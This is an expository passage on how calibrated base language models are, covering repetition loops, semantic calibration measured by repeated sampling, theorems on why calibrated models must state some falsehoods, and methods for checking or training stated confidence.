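The base models' loops were almost all strings of digits. These rates are for problems that tend to cause repetition, and on AIME the same base models looped on at most one problem in 30. The penalty probably prevents some loops. The study appeared in January 2026, so it doesn't cover newer models.

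Digit loops persisted even at temperature 1. Some divisions have repeating decimals, so a model may be right to predict the same digits again and fail only by not stopping. Statement loops usually began when the model was stuck. It started many sentences with words such as "But" or "Wait" and rephrased the same ideas before repeating itself exactly. A detector that uses the network's internal state caught 64–76% of these loops before the exact repetition started, on average about 40 sentences ahead, but it also raised a false alarm on 24–34% of normal responses.

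### Confidence without information

Duan and colleagues found that once a loop began, the entropy of the model's predictions dropped towards zero, so the model was almost certain of every token. A growing share of its attention went to recent copies of the repeated text.

Suppose the repeated sentence in the invented language from the start of this section has ten tokens, and its first copy has a surprise of 25 nats, or 2.5 nats per token, which is about the human rate. According to the table of rising probabilities, all later copies together add only 6.9 nats, however many there are. A text with 100 copies therefore has a surprise of 32 nats over 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 97%. For 100 different sentences at the human rate, the typical token probability would be 8%.

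The 97% is a correct prediction that the copying will continue. The probability would be the same if the sentence placed the South Crater at the wrong end of the Moon. Only the first copy's probability reflects what the model had learned about the crater.

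## When are a base model's answers calibrated in meaning?

The probability of a single text is a poor measure of whether its claim is true, because it also depends on the wording, the length and how much the text repeats itself. When a base model answers the same short question many times, the share of answers that agree is a better measure of its confidence, and often a good estimate of the chance that the most common answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues provide the main evidence for this and a theory of why next-token training should produce it. Their results are the strongest argument against calling base models miscalibrated in general.

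### Measuring confidence by repeated answers

As the first section described, the model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning. The researchers sample 50 answers per question. Suppose a model produces these answers when asked for the capital of Australia (the numbers are invented):

| Meaning | Answers out of 50 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 35 | 70% |
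| Sydney | 11 | 22% |
| Melbourne | 4 | 8% |

The model's answer is Canberra, with 70% confidence. That answer is correct, but a single question can't show whether the confidence was right. If the model has about 70% confidence on each of 200 questions, it is semantically calibrated at that level when its most common answer to each question is correct for about 140 of them.

For most mathematical problems, a program extracts the final number from each answer and compares the numbers directly. For other questions, a second language model shortens each answer and judges which of the short versions mean the same thing. (Semantic entropy, a method for detecting false claims, starts from similar groups.)

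The 70% is the chance that the most common answer is correct, not the chance that a single sampled answer is. Suppose a model gives three answers 70%, 22% and 8% of the time, and over many such questions each answer is correct as often as the model gives it. A person who asks once then gets a correct answer with probability 0.70² + 0.22² + 0.08², or about 54%.

The largest group's share also tends to be slightly too high, which makes models look more confident than they are on close questions. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 50%, but one answer will usually be ahead by chance. The leader's average share is 62% with ten samples and 56% with 50. Wang, Xiao and colleagues call this the winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026). They avoid it by using one set of samples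 to pick the answer and another to measure its share. With or without this split, the estimate approaches the true confidence as the number of samples grows.

### Why pretraining should produce it

Suppose a base model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every text that gives this answer by 6/7, and that of every other text by 4/3, would lower the confidence to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer. As with the 70% forecast in the first section, this would lower the average log loss by 0.023 nats, so the model should already have learned the correction in pretraining.

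Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let B be the function that assigns a meaning to each text, k* the model's most probable meaning for question x, and c the total probability of all texts with that meaning. An adjustment τ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence and changes the model q to

$$q_\tau(z \mid x) = \frac{q(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[B(z) = k^*]}}{Z_x}$$

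where the indicator **1** is 1 if text z has the meaning k* and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44. With y for the reference answer, the theorem states that

$$\Pr[B(y) = k^* \mid c] = c \;\text{ for all } c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log q_\tau(y \mid x)] \;\text{ for all } \tau$$

The left side is semantic calibration. The right side means that no adjustment of this kind lowers the log loss.

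To see why they are equivalent, consider a tiny adjustment in the direction τ. The loss changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - \mathbf{1}[B(y) = k^*])\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated, the difference in the inner brackets averages to zero at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero for every τ. The loss is convex in the adjustment, so a point where it is flat in every direction is a minimum. If the model is overconfident at 70%, the rate is not zero for a τ that acts only at 70%, so a small adjustment there lowers the loss.

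The theorem holds for any way of grouping texts, even by their last letter, so it can't by itself explain why base models should be calibrated in meaning. Whether they are depends on which adjustments a network can easily learn.

### The model has to foresee its answer

The adjustment concerns whole texts, but a model chooses one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Canberra" half the time and with "The" the other half. After "The", 40% of its answers end up meaning Canberra, so its total confidence in Canberra is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. To reduce this to 0.6 as above, the model has to make three changes:

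| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with "Canberra" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Starting with "The" | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Meaning Canberra after "The" | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The new probabilities add up to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.30 = 0.60. Two of the changes affect the first token. To make them, the network must have some internal estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely it is to answer Canberra and how likely it is to give that answer after each opening.

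In general, the adjusted probability of the next token is proportional to

$$q(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(g_0)} - 1)\, g_i\bigr]$$

Here, g₀ is the probability, before the first token, that the answer will have the meaning k*, and gᵢ is the same probability after token i. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from these values. The network needs to predict only its own answer, which may be wrong.

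The evidence for the complete argument is uneven:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to having no adjustment that lowers the loss | Full proof |
| A model that foresees its own answers can easily learn the adjustments | Proof that a small circuit can compute them, but not that training would find it |
| Pretraining makes every adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumption, with a proof for a simplified case |

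The researchers predict from this that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone. They also assume that the model behaves as if its training data had included the test questions. A model can be calibrated on several kinds of questions at once if it can also tell the kinds apart, which is likely for trivia and algebra.

### What the experiments found

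The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in over 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. The question sets were GSM8K (school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math problems), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions that its creators chose because they were hard for OpenAI's models at the time). Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a sentence or with step-by-step reasoning.

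| Model and style | Mathematics | Trivia and facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base, a few words or a sentence | Calibrated in nearly all tests | Calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base, step by step | Underconfident | Not tested |
| Tuned, a few words or a sentence | Often overconfident | Often overconfident |
| Tuned, step by step | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 | Not tested |

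For base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on size, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration error also showed no link to accuracy, which served as a stand-in for overall capability. A weak model gives more scattered answers, so its confidence is appropriately lower.

Whether the answers were a few words or a full sentence also made little difference, even though phrasing changes the probabilities of individual tokens, as in the Paris example in the first section.

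Base models are better calibrated than some other neural networks, such as image classifiers, which can be severely overconfident. Researchers attribute this to how developers decide when to stop training. Language model developers watch the log loss on new text and stop before it rises, while classifier developers often care only about the error rate and keep training even as the loss gets worse.

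### Why step-by-step reasoning makes base models underconfident

On GSM8K, when a base model reasoned step by step, its most common answer was nearly always correct but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose 30 of its 50 attempts at a question end in the correct number and the other 20 end in a dozen different wrong ones. Its confidence is 60%, but if the most common answer is correct on almost all such questions, its confidence should be close to 100%. The winner's curse can't explain this underconfidence, because it makes confidence too high.

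This fits the theory. To raise its confidence in the correct number, the model would have to change the probabilities of the first words of its reasoning, which requires predicting where that reasoning will end. But writing out the steps is useful because the model can't get the answer without them. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, because they then only had to predict their own guess.

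The theory predicts that calibration can fail with step-by-step reasoning, but it does not predict that the model will be underconfident. The model is probably underconfident because wrong attempts scatter over many different numbers, as they do in majority voting, so the correct number can still be the most common answer with a smaller share of the attempts.

### Testing whether models can foresee their answers

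Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory directly by training models to predict their own answers. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K. They sampled 50 answers per question from each model and kept only the final number. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the network, to predict this number directly from the question. For step-by-step answers, the adapter had to predict the final number without the reasoning.

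The KL divergence between a model's actual answers and the adapter's predictions measures how well the adapter predicted the answers. Five models and three answer styles gave 15 cases. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. The cases with both a large divergence and a high calibration error were the step-by-step answers and the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

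Most of this pattern only separates step-by-step reasoning from direct answers, which could differ in calibration for some other reason. The smallest model's sentences are more informative, because they involve no long reasoning and the probe still flagged them as a problem. But that is one case, in one family of models, on one set of problems. If the result holds more widely, a developer could use the probe, without knowing the correct answers, to find where a base model's agreement with itself is likely to be a good measure of confidence.

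### Why tuned models lose calibration

Pretraining on log loss encourages a model to keep its uncertainty, but training on rewards for correct answers does not. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model earns 0.52 on average by sampling with those probabilities and 0.60 by always answering A. A model that always answers A has a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

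One comparison supports the view that the training objective matters. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, a version fine-tuned on example instructions with log loss, and a version that also had preference training with DPO, a method that doesn't use an ordinary log loss on the correct answer. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Going by this comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues are too broad when they write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration, since fine-tuning with log loss did much less damage.

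Other researchers are trying to restore this kind of calibration by changing the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with one based on how much a model's sampled answers agree. The aim is for samples to agree when they are correct but not when they are wrong.

### Do other studies agree?

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, report that "base models" have poor semantic calibration. They use "base" to mean a model before recalibration, and all three models they tested were instruction-tuned, so this result does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. The finding that these models tend to be overconfident agrees with the results above.

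Lamb and colleagues also show that the sampling temperature matters. Earlier studies often sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution. Lamb and colleagues instead chose the temperature that fitted a set of questions with known answers, which improved the calibration of both the models' tokens and their answers.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, extended the test to long answers, with 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens for simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 for graduate-level science questions. They sampled ten responses per prompt and found that the share of responses with the same final answer was well calibrated, while three other measures of confidence were not. One of these multiplied the confidences of all the tokens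 in a response, so its score fell towards zero for any long answer, correct or not.

But this study doesn't show that base models remain calibrated when they reason at length. The researchers left base models out of this experiment because those models didn't understand the tasks well enough. The tuned models look better calibrated here than in the work of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found many tuned models miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step. The format may explain part of the difference. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models label each option separately as correct or incorrect, so wrong attempts could not scatter over many answers. They also measure each method's calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model that was right 40% of the time at 60% confidence, 60% at 80%, and 80% at 100% would have a perfect correlation and still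 be 20 points overconfident throughout.

In another experiment, Müller and colleagues tested base, tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the answer's letter as the confidence. Calibration was much worse on problems that need several steps of reasoning than on questions about facts. If this also holds for base models alone, the foreseeability condition can't explain it, because a model that answers with a single letter has its whole distribution of answers available at once. The result could still fit the theory if the problems were too unlike the model's training data.

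*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports less favourable results for base models. It compared eight base models with their tuned versions on identifying what a user was asking for in a message. The tuned version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three. Some base models were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.173 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.220 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning cut the ECE by more than half for the two Qwen models.

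Two differences in method may explain this. The models received no solved examples, and without them a base model may not recognize that it should answer with a label. The researchers also used an approximate measure of confidence for free text instead of the share of samples that agree. The study therefore doesn't refute semantic calibration, but it shows that we can't assume a base model is calibrated on a given task.

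Calibration also depends on how confidence is measured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed base models a question with a proposed answer and measured confidence as the probability each model gave to the answer being true. On MMLU, the ECE of this measure was between 0.02 and 0.19, depending on the model. For most models, the ECE was much larger when they wrote their confidence as a percentage, as described in the first section. A base model's text about its own confidence is another prediction of human text, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to be calibrated.

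Before any of these studies, Zhu and colleagues had tested base models on facts in running text. They took 100,000 Wikipedia samples with the names of people, places and other things marked, and had the Pythia models predict the first token of a name. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated. This is the closest independent evidence on open-ended facts, but it concerns one token after a human-written prefix. That token may not identify the answer, since "New" can begin New York or New Zealand.

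Their results on MMLU also show that calibration can improve without accuracy improving. All the Pythia models did only slightly better than guessing, but calibration error fell steadily as the models got larger, because the larger ones were less confident. Next-token calibration improved with size in these tests, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for semantic calibration.

### How far the result extends

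The finding is strong under the conditions tested, but those conditions were favourable. All four sets consist of questions with one short correct answer. Every prompt included five solved examples, which kept the answers in the expected form. In the mathematical sets, the researchers discarded short-style answers that were too long, because some models reasoned step by step even when the examples showed only a final answer.

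A model can also be calibrated over a whole set of questions and still be confidently wrong on some of them. Wang and colleagues stress that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among answers doesn't guarantee correctness. If a common misconception dominates the training data, all 50 samples may repeat it. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Questions chosen this way are not a representative sample of the training text, so minimizing log loss in pretraining does not ensure calibration on them.

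Long open-ended answers raise a different problem, even apart from the rise in entropy as texts get longer. If a model writes 50 short biographies of the same person, probably no two will make exactly the same claims. Each biography then forms its own group, so the confidence is 1 in 50 however accurate the biographies are.

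## How far can a claim generated by a base model be trusted?

A model may write a particular biography only once in 50 attempts even if every statement in it is correct. The probability of generating a claim therefore differs from the chance that the claim is true, and the probability of the exact words differs from both. The wording probability is the model's probability of writing exactly these words after the prompt. The meaning probability is the total probability of all texts that make the same claim. The chance of truth is the share of comparable claims by the model that are true. Here are four invented cases:

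| Prompt | Generated answer | Wording probability | Meaning probability | Chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | A 30-word sentence that names Canberra | Very low | High | High |
| Tell me something about France. | France borders Belgium. | Low | Low | High |
| Why do bulls charge at red capes? | Because red makes them angry. | High | High | Low |
| When was our village baker born? | 7 March | Low | Low | Low |

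The remark about Belgium is one of thousands of true remarks about France, so its low meaning probability is no reason to doubt it. Meaning probability can estimate truth only when a prompt has one correct answer. The explanation about bulls is a popular mistake, since bulls react to the movement of the cape, and its high probability reflects how often people write it.

After the same prompt, the probability of a claim's exact wording can't exceed the probability of its meaning, because that wording is one of the texts with that meaning. A single token can have a much higher probability than either. Suppose a model begins its answer about the date of a battle with "18" in 5% of samples, and then gives "12" a probability of 95%. The last token has a probability of 95%, but the model gives the date 1812 in only about 5% of its answers.

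### What one sampled answer is worth

A single sampled answer is right less often than the model's most common answer. If answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are calibrated, the most probable answer is right 60% of the time, but a single random sample is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. If each answer is one token, sampling at temperature 0.5 changes the frequencies to 78%, 20% and 2%, and a single sample is then right 53% of the time. However, the top answer's frequency is no longer calibrated, because it appears in 78% of samples but is still right only 60% of the time.

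The 46% figure also assumes that the less probable answers are calibrated, which the tests of semantic calibration in the previous section did not measure. If only the top answer is calibrated, a single sample could be right anywhere from 36% of the time (if the other two answers are never correct) to 48% (if the second is correct whenever the first is wrong).

### Why a calibrated model must generate some falsehoods

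Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if its training data contain none. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts human text well should give such sentences a fair probability, but any that it makes up will almost certainly be false.

Their definition of calibration concerns pieces of information instead of tokens. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates a text containing the information y, and p(y) the probability that a human text contains it. The model is calibrated if, for every z,

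$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\bigl[p(y) \mid g(y) = z\bigr] = z$$

The pieces of information that the model generates with probability z have an average probability of z in human text. This compares the model with what people write, not with what is true. Kalai and Vempala connect the two by assuming that every training document is true. They also assume that the documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that nobody could work out from the training data which of the unseen claims are true.

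Suppose a million training documents each describe a lunch, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that no other document mentions. Any of those 200,000 lunches would have been new if its document had come last, so about 20% of future human documents should describe a lunch that is missing from the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and the same count of things seen once gives the rate of derailing in Cao and colleagues' model of drift. A calibrated model must give unseen lunches about 20% of its probability, because otherwise it would give too much to the ones it has seen. It can't tell the true unseen lunches from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false ones.

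With a probability of at least 99% over the training data, the general bound is

$$\text{false claims} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where F is the set of true claims of this kind, H is the set of false ones, and n is the number of training documents. In the example, the last term is 0.007. If there are a million false lunches for each true one, the term before it is 0.0003. At least 19% of the model's lunches are then false, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose rate of false claims is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so a much better bound is impossible.

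The argument does not apply to every kind of fact. Book titles usually appear in many places, and a model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for false claims about either. They suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a network too small to store every title. They also say that real documents, which contain many related facts, might allow a lower rate of false claims than their bound.

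These falsehoods are consistent with the model's calibration. The model gives each invented lunch an appropriately tiny probability, but it has to generate some text, and the reader sees a plain statement without the probability.

### Generating true text is harder than recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of error by comparing generation with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test texts are true and drawn as people write them, and half are picked at random from a set E of plausible false texts. The model acts as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. With V for the set of true texts, the model's rate of false generated text satisfies

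$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here δ is the difference between how often human texts exceed the threshold and how often the model's texts do. It measures miscalibration, and an outsider can estimate it from samples. Pretraining should make δ small, for the reason given in the first section.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test. Suppose the model accepts a share a of all false texts. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them with a total probability of more than a. Suppose it also rejects true texts that make up a share b of human writing. If δ is small, the share of the model's own texts that fall below the threshold is also about b. True texts are few compared with false ones, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that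 b must be false texts. The model therefore generates false text with a probability of about a + b or more. Its error rate on the test is half of a + b, because true and false texts each make up half of the test. A model that fails the test 10% of the time must then generate false text at least 20% of the time, minus the small terms.

Birthdays show how the newer result improves on the earlier one. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the term 300|F|/|H| in the earlier bound is 0.82, and that bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a version for questions, where "I don't know" is also a valid answer, and the corresponding term is only 2/364. If 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear only once, a calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

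Errors can also arise because the model is too simple. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the sentence begins with "She" half the time and "He" the other half, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

Kalai and colleagues stress that only base models have to make such errors. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly miscalibrated in their sense, since people rarely write that way. For facts that appear once in the training data, a developer can reduce falsehoods only by moving the model away from the distribution that pretraining aims for.

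### Should an answer's frequency equal the confidence in it?

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that how often a model gives an answer should differ from its confidence in that answer. Someone predicting a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should say heads every time, with 60% confidence. They criticize Kalai and Vempala, among others, for assuming that calibration is appropriate for generated text. Wagner and Abend regard a tuned model as doing what a good predictor should when it gives its best guess more often than that guess is correct.

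Their objection also applies to base models when the human text consists of predictions. Suppose weather forecasters write "It will rain" whenever they consider rain more likely than not. After a description of weather that brings rain 60% of the time, every human text continues with "It will rain", so a perfect model gives that sentence a probability of 100%. That probability is calibrated for the text but overstates the chance of rain.

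A model can also give an answer less often than the answer is likely to be right. If 101 people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that reproduces the split among such people gives the majority's answer only 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend also cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced these opinions would say the Earth is flat in one answer out of ten, although the claim does not have a 10% chance of being true.

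The objection is convincing about how a question-answering tool should behave, but it conflicts with Kalai and Vempala less than it seems. Their theorem describes what pretraining produces, and Wagner and Abend agree that a model completing text should follow the frequencies in human text. Researchers have to test whether those frequencies also match the truth for each kind of question. Nakkiran and colleagues found that they match for short answers to trivia and mathematics questions, where people mostly write down facts they have looked up or worked out.

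Wagner and Abend propose that models should state their probabilities in the text instead. They admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. The base models in the first section did much worse when they wrote out percentages than when researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters.

### Why a model's later text is weak support for its claims

When a person gives a date and adds details that fit it, the details make the date more credible, because someone who had the wrong date would often lack them. But a base model conditions its details on the date it has already written. If it has written that a bridge opened in 1931, it may go on to describe a ceremony in the spring of 1931. If it had written 1913, it would have placed the ceremony in 1913.

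Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true. The table uses invented numbers to compare two sources that differ in how often they add a supporting detail.

| Source | Adds support after a true claim | Adds support after a false claim | Chance of truth once support appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed person | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Model continuing its own text | 90% | 85% | 61% |

The support a model writes for a claim barely changes the chance that the claim is true, because the model would have written support whether the claim was true or false. The probability the model gives its text is no better evidence. The false factorizations that GPT-4 wrote to defend a wrong answer were likely continuations of that answer, and in the long SALT answers, token probabilities were often little better than chance at ranking correct units above wrong ones.

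Some of the text that follows a claim provides evidence about whether the claim is true. If the model later generates a retraction, that is a reason to doubt the claim. If it generates a calculation, the reader can check the steps regardless of who wrote them.

### Checking a claim by sampling again

Resampling gives the model a chance to write something else, and the checker can group the answers by meaning, as in the tests of semantic calibration. Semantic entropy summarizes how much they agree in one number,

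$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

where P_k is the share of answers with meaning k. It is 0 when all answers agree and 0.90 nats for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ten answers that are all different give 2.3 nats. Entropy can rank claims from more to less doubtful, but unlike the share of the largest group it is not an estimate of the chance that an answer is correct.

Two tests of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 by Kalai and colleagues show when this check works. They asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling the model to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so resampling would have exposed the guesses. They also asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model always answered 2 or 3, although the correct number is 1, so at least five of the ten answers agreed on a wrong number.

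Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a calibrated model must make errors on facts like birthdays. Resampling should help most with these facts, because a calibrated model that has no information about a date spreads its probability over many dates, so its samples disagree. Resampling is much less useful for misconceptions and tasks the model consistently gets wrong.

Grouping the answers can be difficult too. Wagner and Abend ask which group an answer such as "probably heads" belongs in, and each claim in a long answer would need its own groups. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They gave the base model Llama 2 7B a prompt with eight example answers and had it write eight paragraphs on a topic. Another language model then merged the eight paragraphs into one, adding a statement of confidence to each claim based on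 how many of them contained it.

The test used a simulated reader, a language model instructed to ignore its own knowledge. The reader received the merged paragraph, answered a specific question about the topic, and gave probabilities for the possible answers. On trivia questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.112 with the merged paragraph and 0.381 with a single paragraph from the same model. Its accuracy was nearly the same (64% and 62%).

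The 0.381 is almost exactly the reader's error rate. A reader who relies on a paragraph that states no confidence treats it as certain, so the reader is overconfident by however often such paragraphs are wrong. The base model's uncertainty is in its probabilities, which a single paragraph doesn't show.

The merged paragraphs were much less well calibrated on expert biomedical questions, with an ECE of 0.374. The reader answered only 40% of these questions correctly, so a calibration error this large is almost certainly overconfidence. This suggests that the eight paragraphs often agreed on wrong claims.

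### Asking about a claim separately

A checker can also put a claim alone in a new prompt and ask the model whether it is true. This removes the earlier text, which may have made a false claim probable. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims this way, but the experiment included no true claims, so it did not measure how often the model wrongly rejects those.

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are true and a check rejects 87% of the false ones. If it also rejects 10% of the true ones, 97% of the claims that pass are true. If it rejects 87% of the true ones, only 80% of the claims that pass are true, so the check has discarded most of the claims without making the rest more reliable.

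Base models also differ in how well calibrated they are on such questions, as the MMLU results in the previous section showed. The check can catch mistakes caused by the preceding text, but the model will probably accept a false claim if it would make the same mistake when asked a fresh question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to express its confidence within long answers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated predictions about related questions. This definition avoids assigning one probability to a text with many claims.

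They first fine-tuned the model on merged paragraphs of the kind described above, so that it learned to write phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" in a single attempt. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \log f(x, z)_y$$

where z is the model's text, x is a question about its topic, y is the correct answer, and f is the probability that a reader gives to y after reading z. (A smaller trained network stood in for the reader, and further terms kept its probabilities adding up to one and the model close to its starting point.) This is the log loss of pretraining with the sign reversed, but it applies to what a reader concludes from the model's own text, so it covers free generation.

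For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model with a reward for correct answers only. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the simulated reader. For biographies, they calculated ECE over individual claims instead.

| Questions | One paragraph from the base model | Eight paragraphs merged | Trained for correctness | Trained for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
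| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.381 | 0.112 | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 0.384 | 0.104 | 0.359 | 0.088 |
| School science (SciQ) | 0.449 | 0.295 | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.623 | 0.374 | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | – | – | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Training for calibration worked about as well as merging eight paragraphs, or better, and the trained model wrote only one. Results with human readers were similar on trivia, with an ECE of 0.116 for the model trained for calibration and 0.404 for the one trained for correctness. All the training questions were trivia, and calibration was worse on questions less similar to them. In biographies, 47% of the calibrated model's claims were true, compared with 40% for the other model. Band and colleagues attribute some of this advantage to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

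Asking GPT-4 for probabilities helped less than showing it examples. When the researchers told it to indicate its uncertainty, its ECE on trivia fell only from 0.220 to 0.212. When they instead showed it eight examples of merged paragraphs, its ECE fell to 0.119. Wagner and Abend recommend stated confidence and distrust the frequencies, but stated confidence worked best here when the examples based it on those frequencies.

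### Which checks survive a consistent mistake?

| Check | Does it need a calibrated base model? | What happens if the model is consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling again and grouping by meaning | Yes, to read the share of agreeing answers as a probability | It fails, because the wrong answers agree |
| Asking about the claim separately | Yes, on whether claims are true | It fails, unless the mistake came from the earlier text |
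| Training for calibrated answers | Only for the first step, which uses frequencies | It can lower confidence on a whole type of question, but may miss a single misconception |

The reinforcement learning step can correct a consistent mistake because its reward uses known correct answers. The other two checks use only the model's own output, so they can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

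Comparing the claim with an outside source doesn't depend on the model's calibration. Kalai and Vempala suggest consulting a database of facts during generation, even one built only from the training data. Kalai and colleagues caution that searching may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the Ds in a word.

### What a reader may infer

A reader who sees just the text of one short answer can judge it only by the model's average accuracy on such questions. Sampling 50 answers tells the reader more, provided that the question has one correct answer and isn't about a popular misconception, the prompt contains examples, the model answers without long reasoning, and the temperature is 1. Under these conditions, if 30 of the 50 answers agree, they have about a 60% chance of being right. The probability that the model assigns to a single wording also helps, because the answer's meaning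 is at least as probable as any one wording of it.

Suppose a long passage contains 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. On average, two of them are false. The chance that the whole passage is correct is 12% if the mistakes are independent, and higher if they tend to occur together. The 90% figure is also doubtful, because calibration on short answers doesn't guarantee calibration after a page of the model's own text. A reader who wants to check one particular claim can turn it into a question with a single answer and sample the model's answers to it in a new prompt.

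A highly probable passage may be short or repetitive, and the most probable passages are often bad, a pattern called the likelihood trap. Comparing probabilities makes sense only between answers of similar length to the same prompt. If a very probable passage is neither short nor repetitive, the model may be reproducing text that appears many times in its training data. That is some evidence in its favour, since Kalai and Vempala's argument gives no statistical reason for errors on frequently repeated facts. But the false explanation about bulls and red capes is also repeated often, so the reader can infer only that people commonly write such a claim, and still needs a source to check whether it is true.
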